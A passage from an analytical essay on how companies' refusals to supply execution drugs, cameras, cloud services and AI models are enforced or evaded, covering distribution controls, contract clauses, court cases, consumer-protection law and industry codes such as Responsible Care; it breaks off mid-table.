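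Governor Jay Nixon said on 7 October that the executions would go ahead as scheduled. Four days later he stopped the one set for 23 October and gave public health as one of his reasons in a statement published by St. Louis Public Radio. On 22 October the Missouri Department of Corrections (2013) announced that it would use pentobarbital instead.

The threat to hospitals worked where the distribution controls had failed because it gave the customer something to lose from the refused use, which refusals rarely do. But it would be a bad model for a company to copy deliberately, since surgical patients would have suffered for Missouri's decision. It also depended on unusual facts. Missouri's own voters needed the product, most of it came from abroad, and a foreign government was willing to cut it off. None of this was true of pentobarbital, which Missouri turned to next.

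### Pfizer's version

Pfizer acquired its potential execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. The Intercept noted that Pfizer itself had never been known to supply drugs for an execution, and Hospira had already prohibited that use, according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*. In May 2016, Pfizer added a distribution system for seven drugs, which the broadcaster GBH lists as pancuronium bromide, potassium chloride, propofol, midazolam, hydromorphone, rocuronium bromide and vecuronium bromide.

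Pfizer sells these drugs only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers, who must agree not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers must also sign an end-use certificate stating that they will use the drug only for "medically prescribed patient care", never for a penal purpose, and that they will not pass it on to anyone else.

Pfizer left much of the checking to wholesalers, probably because hospitals everywhere use drugs such as propofol and potassium chloride. It promised to monitor distribution and act on any breaches, according to Business Standard. Unlike Lundbeck, it did not announce that it would review each order before shipment.

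The certificate addresses a kind of leak that had already happened elsewhere. In 2014 a Louisiana hospital sent 20 vials of hydromorphone to prison officials without knowing that they wanted it for an execution. A hospital official later said, "Had we known of the real use, we never would have done it." A public hospital that has signed Pfizer's certificate has a reason to ask about the intended use before supplying a drug to a neighbouring institution. A prison official can still deceive the hospital by lying about the purpose, but someone would then have to explain why a written promise was broken.

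Pfizer's move may not have reduced supply much. The New York Times called the company the last open-market source of execution drugs, but The Intercept reported that most states still executing people already relied on compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and Texas said it expected no effect. The controls mainly closed off a source that those states might otherwise have gone back to.

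Later distribution controls were also easier to build than Lundbeck's. Maya Foa of Reprieve, who had by then worked with about two dozen drug companies, told The Intercept that "the terrain is much more mapped out". A company that refuses late can copy contract terms, forms and lists of buyers from those that refused early, so its refusal takes less work to maintain.

### A distributor defeats Polaroid

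Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, had trouble with a distributor forty years before the drug makers did. In 1970 black employees protested that the company's identification system was helping South Africa to produce passbooks, which every black South African had to carry and which the government used to control where they lived and travelled. Polaroid denied it. In a memo quoted in Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, the company said it had sold all its ID systems to an independent local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, for resale to industrial users.

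In 1971 Polaroid announced in full-page newspaper advertisements that it condemned apartheid and would keep selling to private companies in South Africa but not to the government, according to Facing History's *What Is Ethical?*. The policy lasted until 1977, when it became public that Frank & Hirsch was selling Polaroid film to the government for passbooks, as the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* recounts. An article by Robert Lenzner of the Boston Globe prompted Polaroid to cut all business ties with South Africa on 21 November. Management denied knowing about the sales, according to the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*.

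The denial may be true, but that would mean nobody at Polaroid had found out in six years who was buying from its own distributor. Polaroid already sold through a single channel, as Lundbeck later did, but Lundbeck also checked the final buyer. Frank & Hirsch earned the profit on each sale to the government (m), while Polaroid suffered the damage to its reputation (b). Fresenius Kabi fixed this mismatch when it suspended Morris & Dickson, because a diverted carton then cost the distributor far more than the distributor had earned on it.

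(A refusal that leaks can still influence other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2015) argues that Polaroid's South African initiatives led other American firms to question their presence there and inspired student campaigns for divestment.)

### Goods, hosted services and released weights

Film and drug vials permanently leave the seller's possession. A hosted service gives customers software or storage on the provider's machines, and the provider can switch the service off. A company that releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives other people a complete copy to run on their own machines.

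| What the company supplies | What it can see | How it can stop the refused use | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Orders, but little after delivery | Refuse further orders | Remaining stock, until it runs out or expires |
| Hosted services | Accounts and consumption; content only by giving up customer privacy | Disable the account | Its data, if it can move them in time |
| Released weights | Almost nothing | Withhold later models | A full working copy, for good |

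In theory, a supplier has the most control when it hosts its product itself. Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit shows how much of that control remains in practice.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after press reports about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

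On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The system handled millions of calls a day. The suspected breach was therefore on Microsoft's own machines, where it should have been easiest to find. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. On 25 September the company's president announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

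The May review missed this partly because of its witnesses, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB: "those who knew most told the least." Some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200 and worked directly with it to adapt Azure to its needs. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv. A supplier's own sales and engineering staff can therefore undermine its restrictions as much as any outside distributor.

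The other obstacle was Microsoft's promise to customers that it will not read their content in an investigation of this kind. Smith said the company never opened the ministry's files. It worked from its own financial statements, emails and internal documents. These showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported elements of The Guardian's report. But consumption figures don't show whether the stored files are intercepted calls or payroll records. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

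A cloud provider could monitor its customers more closely, but hospitals, banks and newspapers use the same cloud and have good reasons not to want the provider to see their data. The privacy promise that protects them also protects forbidden uses, and Microsoft would probably lose more business by dropping it than by tolerating an occasional breach of its rules on use.

Microsoft's cutoff came fifty days after the article, by which time the calls had probably been moved. An extract from The Guardian published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own involvement, but there is no sign that this stopped the surveillance. To do more, it would have had to freeze the account before investigating, and every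 other government customer would have wondered whether the same could happen to it.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, said the company was strengthening its review of national-security contracts before signing them and had given employees an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. Both measures make sense for a provider that has promised not to look inside customers' files, because they collect information from people instead. The rest of Microsoft's business with the ministry continues.

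Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't cut off users who break its terms. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reports that in June 2024 six Chinese researchers, from institutions that included two under the People's Liberation Army, described an AI tool for potential military use that they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's ban on military use did not stop them, because Meta had no order to review and no account to close. The report is evidence that the tool was developed, but it doesn't prove that any army relied on it.

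RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that people can modify released models for purposes their makers never intended, including military ones. Prisons have to replace execution drugs when they expire, and Unit 8200 needed cloud storage every day, so their suppliers had repeated opportunities to refuse. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need its maker to supply it again, so the maker has no later opportunity to refuse.

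### Choosing a control and finding the leaks

For a manufacturer, the choice depends largely on how many legitimate buyers there are and how much they need the product. Hospira's exit guaranteed that no new vials of thiopental would reach a prison, but it also kept them from every patient whose doctor preferred the drug. Lundbeck's order-by-order review suits a product with few buyers, while Pfizer's certificates suit one that thousands of hospitals buy. The cost test leaves out the cost of running such systems, which matters for a high-volume product with thin margins.

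The maker must also decide whether to refuse certain buyers or certain uses. Fresenius Kabi refused to supply propofol to any corrections department, a rule that a shipping clerk can apply by checking the address. Pfizer's wholesalers promise not to resell to prisons "for use in lethal injections", which still allows sales for prisoners' medical care but requires someone to judge the buyer's purpose.

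A provider of hosted services has to decide in advance what it may inspect and what evidence justifies cutting off a customer, since a customer under suspicion can move its data during a legal review. An AI developer has to decide even earlier, before it releases a model. It can host the model and keep the power to close accounts, or it can release the weights, in which case its refusal binds only people who choose to respect the licence. The benefits to research and competition may justify releasing the weights, but a developer that does so shouldn't describe its policy as if it controlled who uses the model.

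Outsiders discovered most of these leaks, whatever the control. Reporters told Lundbeck about the executions, exposed Polaroid's distributor and found Unit 8200's recordings. Reuters learned about the Llama tool from a paper by the researchers who built it. The ACLU used Missouri's open-records law to obtain more than 500 pages about propofol, and the state agreed to return Morris & Dickson's carton the day after it released documents. Morris & Dickson was the only company that noticed its own mistake. These cases may make companies look worse at detecting diversions than they are, because a supplier that catches one early has no reason to publicise it.

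Several states have since made such discoveries much harder. Georgia made the identity of its drug suppliers a "confidential state secret" in March 2013. In October that year, Missouri added its suppliers to the "execution team", whose members' names it keeps from the public, and the ACLU took the propofol records off its website. Officials say secrecy protects pharmacies from threats, though The Intercept found virtually no evidence of such threats. Robert Dunham, then head of the Death Penalty Information Center, said the real purpose was "to keep the manufacturers in the dark about misuse of their products".

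Ordinary safety records can still help a manufacturer trace drugs that reach prisons. When Hospira recalled propofol in 2013, Missouri's prison department first reported that it had none of the affected vials, then two weeks later admitted that it did. Hospitals and pharmacies must be able to trace a bad batch, and a manufacturer can use the same batch numbers to work out which distributor supplied a prison, but only if someone sees the vial or its paperwork. Where the state hides both, the manufacturer depends on its distributors to report their own mistakes, as Morris & Dickson did, and they have little reason to do so unless their contracts penalize hiding a mistake more than reporting it.

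## Contracts that survive a sale, and what courts do about a breach

Lundbeck ran its distribution system for Nembutal for less than six months before selling the drug in December 2011 to Oak Pharmaceuticals, a subsidiary of the Illinois drug maker Akorn. A company that buys a product doesn't automatically take on the seller's promises about it, so Lundbeck had to write its refusal into the sale contract.

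The Pharma Letter's *Lundbeck divests three branded injectables to Akorn* (2011) reported that Akorn would continue the restricted programme. The Associated Press wrote that the system "will remain in place", as quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*. But the contract, which Akorn (2011) filed with the American securities regulator, required the buyer to follow Lundbeck's distribution plan for Nembutal only "until the entry of the first Nembutal Generic Entrant" (clause 8.12).

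### What clause 8.12 did

Under the contract, a generic version of Nembutal could end the restriction only if American regulators had approved it as equivalent and the buyer, Akorn, had no financial interest in it. Akorn therefore couldn't end the restriction by launching its own generic.

The end date probably reflects a worry about competition. Once prisons could buy pentobarbital elsewhere, Akorn would have continued to refuse orders without keeping the drug out of executions. But this assumes that the new competitor would sell to prisons, and the clause would lapse even if the competitor's controls were stricter than Lundbeck's. Lundbeck also did not control the timing, since any company that launched a generic would end the restriction, perhaps without knowing it existed.

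While the clause was in force, Lundbeck could ask a court to order the buyer to obey it (specific performance). That remedy mattered because the contract ruled out compensation for indirect losses, which would probably have included damage to Lundbeck's reputation. Lundbeck could not cancel the sale and take the drug back.

The contract had much stricter terms for another drug in the deal, Diuril. If the buyer was to blame for missing a deadline to transfer Diuril's manufacture, it would owe Lundbeck a penalty of 75 percent of a year's gross Diuril sales for each year of delay. Clause 8.12 set no penalty. The buyer's parent company, Akorn, guaranteed some of the buyer's payments but not its promise about Nembutal.

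Nobody outside the deal could enforce the restriction either, because the contract expressly denied rights to third parties. A prisoner facing execution with diverted Nembutal could not have relied on it, and neither could Reprieve, the campaign group that had helped persuade Lundbeck to act. The two companies could also have amended or waived the clause in writing without anyone else's consent.

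### Generics arrive and Akorn closes

Sagent Pharmaceuticals has marketed a generic pentobarbital injection since 19 April 2017, according to HelloPharmacist's *pentobarbital sodium 50 mg/mL Injection, Solution*, which compiles regulatory data. The restriction therefore lasted at most five years and four months. It may have ended sooner. The drug database PharmaCompass links to a May 2016 notice about the approval of Mylan's version, and the contract's definitions don't specify whether "entry" means approval or first sale. Regulators approved another generic injection in November 2017.

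Akorn had already announced its own refusal on 4 March 2015. It said it would sell nothing directly to prisons and would sell "known components of lethal injection protocols" only through selected wholesalers (Akorn, 2015). It named midazolam and hydromorphone but not pentobarbital, although the general wording would cover it. The wholesalers had to use their "best efforts" to keep the drugs out of prisons, a weaker promise than the one Lundbeck had required each buyer to sign.

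Akorn also tried to recover drugs it had already sold. Its general counsel asked Alabama to return any bought for executions "for a full refund", Lockette reported in *Drugmaker asks Ala. to return lethal injection drugs*. Several states that received such a letter did not plan to answer it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Pharma Company To Death Penalty States*. They had no contract with Akorn that obliged them to return the drugs.

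After clause 8.12 lapsed, only Akorn's policy kept its pentobarbital from prisons, and Akorn could change that policy without anyone else's consent. In February 2023 Akorn dismissed all its staff and filed for liquidation, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Generic Drugmaker Akorn to Liquidate After Axing All Employees* (2023). The trustee raised about $309 million at a three-day auction that led to 21 separate sales, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Expediting Your Most Urgent Bankruptcy Estate Sales*.

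A refusal is hard to preserve through bankruptcy. The trustee works for the creditors, who want the highest price, and American law often lets a trustee abandon burdensome contracts and sell property free of other people's claims. PharmaCompass has since listed Nembutal injection under another company, Rising Pharmaceuticals. Rising may have restrictions of its own, but Lundbeck can't use the 2011 contract to demand them.

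But generic competition did not necessarily give prisons a new supplier. Hikma also sells generic pentobarbital, according to Find-A-Code's *pentobarbital sodium*, but it had objected in October 2016 to the use of "any of our products" in executions. A clause that ended only when a competitor began supplying prisons would have addressed Akorn's likely concern and might have lasted much longer.

### Who can enforce a resale restriction

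A drug maker can sue a wholesaler for breach of contract if it resells vials to a prison after promising not to. The maker can also stop supplying the wholesaler, as Fresenius Kabi did with Morris & Dickson. But the prison has promised the maker nothing, and if the vials reach it through a hospital, the maker may have no contract with either the hospital or the prison.

American courts have long resisted sellers' attempts to keep conditions on goods after selling them. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher printed a notice in a novel forbidding dealers to sell it for less than a dollar. Macy's sold it for 89 cents. The Supreme Court ruled that the publisher's copyright did not let it control the price once it had sold the book. This is the first-sale rule, and patent law has a similar rule called exhaustion.

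The Court applied that rule in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not pass them on. Impression Products acquired used cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The Court held that Lexmark had used up its patent rights in the cartridges by selling them, even if its contracts with customers were enforceable. Lexmark could still pursue customers for breaking those contracts, but it could not use its patents against Impression Products.

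The rule exists for good reasons. People who buy second-hand cars or books shouldn't have to find out what every previous owner agreed to, and manufacturers could use conditions that bind later buyers to stop repairs or keep prices high. A drug maker that wants to keep its product out of executions is asking for a power that other companies would use for much worse ends.

The rule leaves the maker several ways to act against a later buyer:

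- If the buyer lied to get the goods, the maker or distributor it deceived may be able to recover them. A later purchaser who paid in good faith can usually keep them, so it matters what that purchaser knew.

- Someone who knowingly persuades a distributor to break its contract may be liable for interfering with that contract. A warning letter sent before the purchase makes it harder for the buyer to plead ignorance.

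- The rule covers only the item sold. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer who bought patented soybeans could not grow new generations of them without permission. Copying is a separate act that the owner of the rights may still control.

- A licence may avoid the rule altogether. Software companies usually license their programs instead of selling them, and a customer of a hosted service never receives a copy. An AI developer that releases its model's weights also attaches a licence, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects numbers that a computer produced in training. The developer's case against someone who got a copy from a third party may therefore be weak.

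### Three companies go to court

In April 2017 Arkansas planned to execute eight men in eleven days, before its midazolam expired. Business Insider's *Big Pharma has become a leader in the fight against the death penalty* reported that the wholesaler McKesson and three drug makers objected. McKesson sued in a state court to recover vials of vecuronium bromide, a paralysing drug, that it had sold to the prison department in 2016. McKesson said that the department had bought the drug through an account meant for medical supplies, and that it kept both the vials and the money after McKesson asked for the drug back and refunded the price.

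On 14 April a judge barred Arkansas from using the drug. Three days later the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the order and took the judge off all death-penalty cases, because he had joined a protest against executions on the day he issued the order. McKesson had dropped its suit when a federal court stopped the executions for other reasons, but it sued again after an appeals court let them resume. At the new hearing a prison official testified that he had ordered the drug by telephone and text message and kept no records. On 19 April a second judge also ruled for McKesson. The state's Supreme Court suspended that order the next day, and Arkansas executed Ledell Lee that night and three more men within a week.

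Alvogen, a maker of midazolam, had more success in Nevada. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier on the evening of 11 July 2018 with three drugs, including midazolam that it had bought through the distributor Cardinal Health. Alvogen sued the day before. It said it had written to Nevada in April to object to the drug's use in executions, and that the state had then bought it by "subterfuge" and had it sent to a Las Vegas office to hide the purpose. Nevada replied that it routinely received drugs there and had deceived nobody.

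On the morning of the execution, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez temporarily barred the state from using Alvogen's midazolam, and Nevada called it off. Hikma and Sandoz, which made the other two drugs, joined the case. In September the judge extended the ban on the midazolam until trial. Dozier killed himself in prison in January 2019. Nevada settled with the companies in 2020 and agreed to return their drugs, so the case ended without a final ruling on whether a manufacturer can recover a drug that a state has bought from a distributor.

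Less than a month after the Nevada order, and a week before Nebraska planned to execute Carey Dean Moore, Fresenius Kabi sued the state in federal court. According to its *Pharmaceutical Products and Lethal Injection*, the company takes no position on capital punishment but opposes the use of its drugs in executions. Nebraska wouldn't name its supplier, but Fresenius Kabi inferred from details such as container size that the state had the company's potassium chloride and probably another of its drugs. It argued that the state could have got them only by bypassing the company's distribution contracts.

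Judge Richard Kopf refused to stop Moore's execution. He said a delay would effectively nullify Nebraska law, because the state's drugs would soon expire and it could not realistically replace them. Voters had restored the state's death penalty in 2016. An appeals court upheld Kopf's decision on 13 August, and Nebraska executed Moore the next day.

### Why only Nevada had to stop

All three companies asked for emergency orders, which judges rule on before hearing the full evidence. Judges consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair, and how a delay would affect the other side and the public. A trial normally follows, but in an execution case the emergency ruling may settle everything, because the state uses up the drug if it wins and the execution date passes if it loses.

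Alvogen's best evidence was its letter, which made it hard for Nevada to claim that it had bought the drug without knowing the maker objected. Nebraska's secrecy about its supplier weakened Fresenius Kabi's case, because the company couldn't prove that the drugs were its own, let alone show how the state had got them.

Evidence doesn't explain the outcome in Arkansas, however. McKesson had sold directly to the state and refunded the price, so it appeared to have a stronger claim than Alvogen, and it persuaded two trial judges. The main difference was that a higher court suspended the order McKesson had won in time for the execution, while the Nevada order stood until the execution date had passed. The prisoners' wishes don't explain the results either, since both Dozier and Moore had stopped fighting their executions. With only three cases, it is hard to tell how much depended on the law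 and how much on which judges heard them.

Fifteen states, led by Arkansas, backed Nevada before its Supreme Court. They described the companies' suits as part of a "guerrilla war against the death penalty", a phrase Justice Samuel Alito used in 2015. They argued that opponents who could not abolish capital punishment through legislatures or the courts were using drug companies to block lawful sentences, and that the companies were suing at the last moment to improve their public image.

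The timing complaint is partly fair, because a late suit puts great pressure on a judge. But states that hide their suppliers and announce their drugs shortly before an execution leave manufacturers little time to sue earlier. The more serious objection is that a company sold a legal product and now wants to decide how an elected government uses it. That objection is strong when the government bought openly from a willing seller, but much weaker when officials knew of a restriction and worked around it.

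All three companies mainly claimed harm to their reputations, because the price of a few vials is trivial. But few people would have known who made Nebraska's drugs if Fresenius Kabi had not sued. A manufacturer may still want the public record to show that it objected, and customers and investors may value that even if it loses the case.

### When a public promise creates legal liability

A company can also face legal claims over its public statements. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertised a ban on military customers while secretly serving them might break this law, but the FTC would have to show that the ban mattered to the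 people who bought the product.

Privacy cases show how the law treats a company that goes back on a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but rented it to marketers. It then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it already held. The company settled with the FTC in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC objected to the broken promise and to applying the new policy retroactively. Applying it only to new customers would not have raised the same objections.

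Google's removal of its weapons promise in 2025 looks more like such a new policy. Google had sold nothing on terms that guaranteed it would never work on weapons. In the cost test, consumer-protection law raises k for a company that keeps advertising a promise while breaking it, but does little to stop the company from deleting the promise first.

Some state laws have gone further. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998 over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court decided that the statements could count as commercial speech, which has less protection if it is false. Nike settled the next year and paid $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether it had misled anyone. Californian voters later narrowed the law, and private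 plaintiffs can now sue only if they have lost money or property.

Investors can sue under securities law if a company misled them about something important to its value. Courts often dismiss such claims when they are based on general ethical language. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. But a judge allowed a shareholder suit against Massey Energy, which had publicised its safety record before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. The case settled for $265 million.

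For a company's lawyers, the vaguest promise is therefore often the safest. Specific wording lets outsiders check a refusal, but it also gives a plaintiff something to use in court, which is one reason a company may resist it.

CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

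So far the inquiry shows only that the FTC is willing to use its existing powers to examine how AI companies handle safety. The FTC has not found that any company deceived anyone, and it has not decided that an acceptable-use policy is a promise to the public. The reported subjects of the inquiry do not include refusals to supply as such. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, so it may affect the companies' behaviour even if it ends without a case.

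### Clauses that a durable contract needs

Drug makers have already standardised part of this work. Hikma put restrictions into its template agreements and asked certain purchasers for written assurances that they would use its products for patients and not for punishment, according to Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the “humane execution”*. Such terms bind direct buyers. A contract that is also meant to survive resale, a change of owner or a quiet breach needs more:

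1. It names the refused use and covers every version of the product. Clause 8.12 mentioned only "Nembutal", which left room to argue about an unbranded version made by Akorn.

2. It runs for a fixed period or ends on an event that defeats its purpose, such as a competitor's sale to a prison. The owner has to announce the end publicly.

3. Each buyer must impose the same terms on the next buyer, including anyone who later acquires the whole product line. The parent company guarantees the promise.

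4. The final buyer signs an end-use certificate before delivery. Sellers send written notice of the restriction to the refused customer as well, so that it can't later claim to have bought in good faith.

5. Distributors keep records, allow inspections and report any diversion within days, with a lighter penalty for mistakes they report themselves.

6. The seller may stop supplying a buyer in breach and buy back unused stock. A hosted service needs the equivalent right to suspend an account.

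7. The contract fixes a payment for each breach, because reputational losses are hard to prove. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, since American courts generally refuse to enforce a mere punishment.

8. The seller may ask a court to order compliance, and the buyer accepts in advance that money would not repair the harm. A judge can still disagree.

9. An independent body may enforce the restriction and must consent before the parties weaken it. Clothing brands accepted something similar after Rana Plaza, when they gave unions the right to take them to arbitration.

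10. If the owner becomes insolvent, the original seller or the independent body has a first right to buy the product. The parties should take bankruptcy advice on this clause, because a trustee may be able to defeat it.

Buyers will pay less for a product with these terms attached, and some will decide not to buy it. Lundbeck might have had to accept a lower price for Nembutal to get a restriction without the generic exit. But it was selling the drug to concentrate on newer products, so the discount might have been small, and Lundbeck would have had to give it only once.

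## Getting competitors to refuse too: codes in chemicals, diamonds, oil and mining

Lundbeck's restriction on Nembutal ended when a competitor arrived. Competition makes a refusal useless against some harms but not against others. A company designing a refusal should work out which kind of harm it faces, because that determines how much it needs its competitors to refuse too.

### When one willing seller is enough

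A prison needs only one supplier. Suppose 25 companies make a drug it could use, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its refusal for a year. The chance that all 25 do so is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. Over five years it is 0.95^125, or about one in 600. For a 90 percent chance that all 25 keep refusing for even one year, each company would need a 99.6 percent chance of doing so.

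Real sellers face the same reporters and governments, so they are more likely to all keep refusing, and also more likely to all give way, than if they decided independently. If all 25 always made the same choice, the chance that they all hold would be 95 percent, the same as for a single company. But each refusal also gives the remaining sellers more reason to sell, because a desperate customer will pay more, which raises m, the profit forgone in the cost test. Arizona paid $1.5 million for 1,000 vials of pentobarbital in 2020. When every competitor refuses, the first to give way gets a monopoly.

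With pollution, by contrast, one company's broken promise doesn't undo the promises others keep. If 25 plants each release four tonnes of a toxic chemical a year, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping a promise to stop, the expected total falls from 100 tonnes to five. A company can therefore do some good alone, unless its customers move their orders to a dirtier rival.

Many harms lie between these two. If most dealers turn away a rebel army's diamonds, the army can probably still sell them, but at a lower price. One company's refusal can also matter when that company is the only supplier, as Lundbeck was for a time, or when the alternatives are much worse. The Pentagon, by contrast, found other AI companies willing to accept the terms Anthropic had refused.

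### Free riders and bad members

Companies often want their whole industry to behave better but hope that others will pay for it. If following a code costs a company $1 million and raises the value of the industry's reputation by $2.5 million, split among 25 companies of equal size, that company gets back only $100,000. It does better by leaving the effort to the other 24, which economists call free riding. This is less of a problem where one company dominates. A company with half of the industry would get back $1.25 million and might follow the code even if nobody else did.

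A code can also attract the wrong members, a problem called adverse selection. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a respected code, and if nobody checks the members, it can join without improving much. As poor performers join, membership becomes a weaker sign of good conduct to outsiders, and a company with a good record may prefer to stay out.

Refusals to supply have the same two problems. A drug maker benefits when the public thinks better of drug makers, whether or not it has refused to sell to prisons. An AI company that would sell to anyone can sign a vague pledge against misuse and look like one that turns customers away.

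### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The American chemical industry had a poor reputation when it began its Responsible Care programme in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year.

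To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used emissions reports that American law had required since 1987. Their study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry that year.

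The members included many large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But they polluted more than comparable non-members, as adverse selection predicts. After 1990 the members cut their emissions no faster than before, while the rest of the industry began cutting faster. Relative to their own branch of the industry, members improved more slowly than non-members.

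This last result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although few companies joined or left the programme during the period, which limited what that test could detect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster. A study of members alone would have missed this, because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry.

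King and Lenox blame the failure on the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". But King and Lenox had no version with penalties to compare, so their study can't show that penalties would have prevented the failure.

Lenox and Nash (2003) came closer to that comparison by studying four trade-association programmes, with a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, since they also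 differed in industries and customers.

A trade group can come to accept strict rules when its members have a commercial reason to, as chemical distributors did. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and later nine more for refusing an on-site inspection. Chemical manufacturers were already auditing distributors under Responsible Care, and a distributor with many suppliers faced a different inspection from each. One demanding code was less trouble than many separate inspections, and a distributor that failed it could lose its suppliers. However, the association kept the names of the expelled companies secret, which limited the damage to their reputations.

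### Later evidence

Data from a longer period also show that Responsible Care did poorly on pollution. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

However, the programme does seem to have reduced accidents. Over the same years it prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. The higher estimate is a reduction of more than two-thirds. The programme probably worked better on accidents than on routine emissions because an explosion stops production and attracts press coverage, which gives a company its own reasons to use good advice on preventing one. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, so a company has less reason to act.

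The chemical industry responded to the criticism. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research, an industry spokesman replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside body. According to the Tuck School of Business, King has cited a federal report that credited the research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

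That credit looks premature, at least for emissions. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that mandatory certification had no discernible effect on their emissions. This suggests that outside inspection is not enough. The certifiers examined management systems, and a company can have an excellent procedure for monitoring its pollution and still pollute. An auditor of a refusal to supply could make the same mistake by confirming that a company screens its customers without finding out who received the product.

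### The legal risk of refusing together

A trade association can expel a member but can do little to a company that never joined. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to punish an outsider by jointly refusing to deal with it or charging it more. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Pitofsky warned that companies can use self-regulation to "damage rivals that they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace". He also thought that outdated readings of the law should not block well-intended codes.

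Companies that agree with each other to turn away a customer can break antitrust law. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers believed that copying was wrong, but the Court held that their boycott would have been illegal even if the law had prohibited copying. Companies that jointly refuse to supply products for executions or weapons have a better motive than protecting sales, but they cannot rely on that motive as a defence.

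The drug makers largely avoided this problem because each announced its own refusal, often after talking to the same campaign group. A company can copy a competitor's published policy without making an agreement with that competitor. This is slower than signing a joint code, and nobody can force a company to keep its policy.

Governments could help by exempting such agreements from antitrust law, or by favoring signatories when they award contracts. Lenox suggests both for environmental codes. Neither measure is likely to help when companies are refusing to supply the government itself.

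### Three extractive codes and a robot pledge

| Code | Who joined | What it rules out | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process, in force since 2003 | Governments, with industry and campaign groups as observers | Trade in rough diamonds without a certificate that they are free of rebel finance | Each government, with review visits by other participants | Suspension, which cuts off legal trade with participants |
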